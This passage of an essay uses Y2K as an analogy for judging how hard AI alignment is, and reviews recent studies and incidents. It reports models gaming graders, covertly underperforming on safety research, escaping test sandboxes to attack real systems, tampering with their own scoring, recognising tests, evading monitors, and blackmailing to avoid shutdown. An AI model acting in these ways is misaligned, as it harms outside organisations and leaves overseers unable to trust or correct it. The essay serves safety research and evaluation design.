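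Y2K also had a date, and by the end of January 2000 people had most of the evidence they were going to get. Alignment has no such date, so a pessimist can always say that the test has not come yet. One advantage of this is that developers can learn from each model before they build the next. Garriga-Alonso expects each aligned model to help supervise a slightly smarter one. In the discussion under his post, Hubinger objected that the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Another commenter replied that several measures of ability had risen at a steady rate. Ten successes in a row are good evidence about the eleventh model if the gaps stay the same size, but if the gaps grow, earlier successes become weaker evidence with each new model.

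One reader of the post thought easy testing must have been the decisive factor. Engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward, but AI researchers have no similar way to test the abilities models will have in five years. They can build misaligned models on purpose and practise on those, but they have to guess whether a naturally misaligned model would behave the same way. AI therefore has no close equivalent to the best evidence about unrepaired Y2K systems, and people will have to rely more on the final outcome, which is weaker evidence.

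Date faults did not try to avoid detection, so hardly anyone testing a payroll program had to ask whether it was deceiving them. A capable AI model, however, might behave well in a test because it recognises the test. If so, good results are likely whether or not the model is aligned, which makes them weaker evidence of alignment. People disagree about how much weaker. Shah told Wiblin that most examples of models lying or scheming do not look like a competent system pursuing an ambitious goal. Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers can examine a model from the inside and use other AI systems to detect deception. These are good reasons to think that some tests still work.

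Repaired Y2K systems also stayed repaired, at least until a date window ran out. As the LessWrong post puts it, there was no "Y2K-Delta" variant to bring the problem back afterward. But developers have to align each new AI model again, and Shah says that a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot from one version to the next. So the smooth arrival of one very capable model would not show that later models would arrive smoothly too.

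Finally, most Y2K failures were recoverable, and they left a record of what unrepaired systems did. If a serious AI failure is impossible to recover from, there will be no similar record of the worst cases, because no one will be left to collect it.

AI might provide better evidence than Y2K did in one respect. If several companies build very capable systems and one of them does almost no safety work, that company will be the counterpart of Italy or Bulgaria. A good outcome there would raise the probability of A much more than a good outcome at a careful company. But researchers would first have to check for spillover, because the careless company may have copied its competitors' published methods or trained its models on the outputs of theirs. One company's misaligned system could also hurt everybody, whereas a firm that ignored Y2K mostly put itself at risk, which is a strong reason not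 to run the comparison deliberately.

### Loeb's lesson about dependence

Loeb thinks Y2K cannot show whether AI will end the world, and that attention to such scenarios may distract people from duller dangers. By the 1990s computers had become part of the power grid, banking and telecommunications, so people who never touched a computer depended on choices programmers had made decades earlier. Loeb sees companies adding AI to many of the same systems to cut costs, so even people who refuse to use it may come to depend on it. In 1974 Robert Bemer was already worried about this kind of dependence, and wondered whether the United States might one day need a "Human Protection Agency".

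This lesson holds whether alignment is easy or hard. A hospital that relies on a perfectly obedient system can still be in trouble when a data centre loses power. But dependence also matters for alignment, because the more essential services depend on a system, the harder it is to switch off when it misbehaves, and the less realistic it becomes to wait for a failure and then repair it.

### Can people fix AI when it fails?

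The closest counterpart to "fix on failure" is the policy Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. They argue that nobody can identify most AI risks before people use the technology, so governments should prepare to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would rely on better email filters and browser protection, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. They think similar defences would help against a misaligned model.

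Resilience requires more preparation than Quiggin's policy did. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems, stronger infrastructure, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents, all of which have to be in place beforehand. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because people would then depend on the same few models, so a single weakness could affect everyone. In terms of the earlier inequality, they think the cost of prevention includes new dangers as well as money.

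They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. But the asteroid is an awkward example for anyone who wants to give such risks a low priority, because astronomers had seven years' warning and instruments that could measure its path, and they used those instruments at once.

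The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) rejects both the label "normal technology" and the idea that control without alignment is enough. It also disputes that organisations will wait until AI is proven before adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis. The AI Futures Project argues that the least cautious users determine how fast AI is adopted, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions arranging it. Its other example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. The company briefly took it offline and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

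The Grok episode partly supports both sides. People used the chatbot before it had been shown to be reliable, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation. But the company noticed the failure quickly and fixed it, which is how resilience should work. Garriga-Alonso uses the same episode to argue that developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake, as engineers do after a bridge collapses. He does not think any new model will be far enough ahead of the others to take over.

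Yudkowsky would reply that the failure that matters allows no second try. Such a failure could kill everyone alive, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that would mean an expected loss of about 8 million lives. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability. They are right that the one-in-a-thousand figure has no firm basis. But a government that relies on repairing failures after they happen is also assuming that the probability of an irreparable one is low enough to accept.

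Hubinger's worry about successor models is harder to address with a resilience policy than a sudden takeover is, because there may be no visible failure until people have already given the systems a great deal of power. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from how they expect, but governments could follow that advice only if warning signs appeared while there was still time to act.

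## What evidence gathered now would help to judge alignment's difficulty later?

A developer can train a current model without a particular safety measure to see directly how it behaves. This is the closest thing AI has to the Y2K tests that set a computer's clock forward, though it can't test models that don't exist yet. Researchers can do it before anyone knows how the AI transition will turn out.

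### Training with a safety measure left out

Developers build much of a model's ability through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually an automated program) scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right things, the two kinds of model behave identically, so good behaviour doesn't show which kind the developers have trained.

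Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They made two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that built up the model's abilities and included no safety training. They then trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then received a task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

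| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over the run, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone.

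For this one fault, the experiment counts against hypothesis A, that the problem is harmless if left alone, because the fault grew as training went on without safety training. But the figures compare earlier and later models that both lacked safety training, so they cannot show how much it would have helped. They come from a single run of a model that OpenAI released in 2025, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A broken promise in a test is also much less serious than a catastrophe, just as a wrong date on a receipt was much less serious than a shop having to close.

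Anthropic came closer to comparing treated and untreated models. Some of the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, known as environments, have flaws that let a model score well by cheating, and Anthropic tries to find and repair these flaws. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything as severe.

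The test probably exaggerates the danger, though. When Anthropic froze its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged a little over 10 per cent of them as faulty in some way. A training run without the checks would have mixed those with many sound ones, and might have produced a better-behaved model than training on 80 flawed ones did. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its checks were worthwhile. A fairer experiment would train on the normal mixture of environments twice, once with the flawed ones repaired and once with them left in. That would be expensive, but it would give an estimate of what an ordinary run without the checks produces.

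Removing a safety measure does not always make a model behave worse. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) compared small models with copies edited to remove most of the effect of safety training. In the edited copies, data theft and tampering fell by 46 per cent for one model and 22 per cent for another, but misbehaviour rose by 40 and 22 per cent for two others. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that safety training could reduce or increase later misbehaviour, depending on how researchers designed the environment. A result for one model and one measure may therefore not hold for another, so researchers need to repeat these tests on every generation of models.

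### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests?

Comparisons between one model and its successor are much more common than untreated cases, and recent results look very good. The first row below comes from Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), which Help Net Security reported in November 2026. The second comes from Anthropic's simulation of a real incident, and the third from a test that OpenAI built after an incident of its own.

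| What the model did | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Claude Mythos 5: 39% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Took a severely harmful action | Claude Mythos 5: about 80% | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5: about 30% |
| Went beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Better training could explain these falls, but so could models' growing ability to recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

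Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, and these were not the same tests as Anthropic's. But suppose the 96 per cent also applied in Anthropic's sandbox. The 3.1 per cent could then come from a model that misbehaves equally rarely whether or not it suspects a test. It could also come from a model that always behaves when it suspects one and misbehaves in

3.1 / 4 ≈ 78 per cent

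of the remaining cases. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 is like the second model, but the average cannot rule it out. Developers could help by publishing the rate separately for cases with and without signs of suspicion.

The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and found that the model's recognition that it was being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour had changed or in which direction.

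A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make it look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated repeat, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so some of them might have held back in a real network. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, give reasons not to rely on this excuse. Mythos 5 often had invalid grounds for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. That seems right, and it means that failing a test is usually more informative than passing one.

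UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The right explanation may differ from test to test. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, since adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. But Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought GPT-6 Astra's frequent remarks about being tested had made Apollo's results much less useful.

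Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method of changing a model's beliefs through training would work for other traits that test recognition obscures. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that a certain kind of task is always a test, train another to believe that it is always real work, and compare how they behave. Telling a model that a test is real isn't enough, because a capable model may not believe it.

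### Failures that look like ordinary results

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model that never went beyond its authorised target, did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions of their purpose. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was described as research to make models more capable. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

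The drop went along with ethical doubts about the work. Many of the tasks were things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse those openly. So the drop is not evidence that Astra was trying to stop people from making AI safe, but it is still a serious failure because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it and the company could not find the exact cause.

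Like the screening software in Sheffield, Astra kept running and returned plausible results. A manager who saw only the 10 per cent figure would have concluded that the tasks were hard. OpenAI could measure the fault because it had a matched comparison. Developers could routinely run such comparisons on any work they give to AI.

The gap also distorts any record of effort. If a developer logs the hours its models spend on safety research and counts them the same as hours on other work, it could credit safety with about 60 per cent more output than it got, since 16 is 1.6 times 10. A later historian would then think the problem took more work than it did, or that the work was less effective than it was.

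Hidden failures may also become more common. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tested new models before release and found that many of the properties such monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI likewise reported that models like Astra could evade its monitoring of written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers instructed them to try, though Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. If this continues, seeing few failures in 2028 will be weaker evidence that alignment is easy than seeing few in 2025, because failures will be more likely to stay hidden. Researchers should therefore plant known failures each year and record how many their monitors catch.

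### Near misses that investigators can replay

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic searched its own records in response, and its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case in transcripts that its first search had missed. In all four cases, developers had given the model a security exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

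The incidents did a small amount of damage and were near misses only in the sense that much worse could have followed. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

UK AISI had a separate incident in its own tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

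The models in these tests had received safety training but ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, so the incidents show what happens when one layer of protection is missing. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors for reviewing reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst one, because Mythos 5's firm claims that everything was simulated led them to the same conclusion.

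AI investigators can return a model to the same point in an incident and run it again, which nobody studying Y2K could do. For example, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. Many organisations would have recorded that as a success. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the good ending may have been luck. Dillon and Tinsley found that people tend to treat near misses as successes, and reruns like these could correct that tendency.

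The incidents also showed how little the earlier tests could detect. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It first publicly described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it had accepted what the models wrote about their surroundings. It withdrew that interpretation six weeks later. Developers should keep the transcripts and the old models, so that later investigators with better tools can correct mistakes like this one.

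Still, in these incidents Anthropic found reckless pursuit of an assigned task, but no sign of goals beyond the task or of attempts to evade oversight. The incidents make it harder to believe that current models are safe without other protections, but they provide little evidence about Hubinger's worry that long training may give a model ambitions of its own.

### Comparing developers

To compare careful developers with careless ones, as people compared the United States with Italy, researchers need to measure both effort and results. One measure of effort is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices. It relies largely on published documents and companies' survey answers, so a company that does good work quietly may get too low a grade.

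Results are harder to compare. When the UK government announced a report on AI trends by UK AISI, it said that protection still varied across companies. The time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. This is encouraging about misuse, but a model that is harder to misuse could still pursue the wrong goal.

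Alignment tests have found similar faults in several companies' models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes 2025 experiments in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports four more failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A fault that appears everywhere may come from training methods that all the companies share, so it is weak evidence about whether extra effort helps.

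Counting real incidents would be worse, because a developer that never looks for them will have none to report. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests. But Anthropic missed its fourth such case at first, and after finding it searched about 481 million transcripts for others.

Spillover between developers also makes comparison harder, as it did with Y2K, when unprepared countries received patches made elsewhere. Developers publish many of their methods. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), for example, describes an early technique, developed with Apollo Research, that any competitor could copy. OpenAI also published details of its July incident, which Anthropic used to design tests. A developer can also train its model on the answers of a competitor's model. The new model may then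 pick up careful behaviour that the competitor worked to instil, and would wrongly appear to behave well without such work. Training on another model's answers can also pass on its faults.

To allow for this, each developer would need to record which published methods it used and how much of its training data came from other companies' models. Researchers could also concentrate on the faults that outside help is least likely to fix. A competitor's fixes won't repair a flawed training environment that only one company uses, just as they wouldn't repair a program that a bank wrote for itself. Reward-seeking is therefore probably better to compare than politeness or refusals, which a model can easily learn from another model's answers.

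The models also need to be about equally capable. A careless company whose model is a year behind may have few incidents because its model is less able to cause them, just as a country with few computers could have few Year 2000 failures without preparing for them.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report of the lecture, he said this because he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. The warning is more useful as evidence than most because it gives a time frame, but it doesn't give a probability.

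The number matters when people judge the forecast. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, a forecaster who meant 10 per cent by "high" will score 0.01, and one who meant 60 per cent will score 0.36. Without a number, Christiano's critics can assume he meant 60 per cent and his defenders can assume he meant 10. It is also unclear how much safety work the warning assumes, so the absence of a takeover after a huge safety effort would not refute it.

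The numbers in this example record are invented. A more useful record would concern something researchers can check sooner, and would distinguish between a problem that was harmless if left alone, one that was serious but solved, and one that was too hard for the effort made.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Date written | 5 December 2026 |
| Test | By the end of 2027, a developer trains two copies of a new model, one with its usual checks on training environments and one without, and runs both through simulated security exercises |
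| Forecast | The copy with the checks takes severely harmful actions in under 5 per cent of runs, and the copy without them in over 30 per cent |
| Probability | 60 per cent, if a developer publishes such a test |
| Effort assumed | Checks as thorough as those Anthropic described in August 2026, with all other training the same |
| Results that would count against it | Under 5 per cent for both copies, or over 30 per cent for both |
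| Who decides | An outside evaluator with all the transcripts |

Someone who believes B should expect the forecast to come true. If both copies stay under 5 per cent, the checks were unnecessary for this fault, which favours A. If both exceed 30 per cent, the checks were not enough, which favours C. Suppose a sceptic gave the forecast only a 20 per cent chance. Its success would triple the odds of the forecaster's view against the sceptic's (0.60/0.20 = 3), and its failure would halve them (0.40/0.80 = 0.5). A quiet outcome alone would shift the odds far less. The evaluator would still have to check whether the copies recognised the exercises as tests, because if both did, that alone could explain two low scores.

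The outside evaluator needs real independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its risks for the research organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers have to take the underlying evidence on trust. Under a later agreement to investigate the four incidents, METR has access to transcripts and staff, which is much better.

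Developers should also commit in advance to which results would change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 was low. But he complained that the company had not made clear what higher score on its separate biological weapons tests would have crossed its next threshold. Anthropic could address the same question for alignment. If 3.1 per cent in a sandbox test counts as reassuring, it could say now whether it would delay the next model's release if that model scored 10 per cent.

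People judging alignment's difficulty later will need a running record of the effort spent on it, which Y2K never had. Anthropic has published parts of one. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training after signs of cheating, in April it froze its environments for about a month, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These figures mix alignment with ordinary security and leave out work by AI systems. A yearly count of the staff time and computing power spent on alignment, with a definition that all the companies share, would be far easier to use.

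Christiano could also turn his warning into a forecast of this kind. If models are learning to game their grading, the gap that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 should appear in newer models and persist after their safety training. He could give a probability of seeing this in 2027, and researchers could check the result two years before his deadline.
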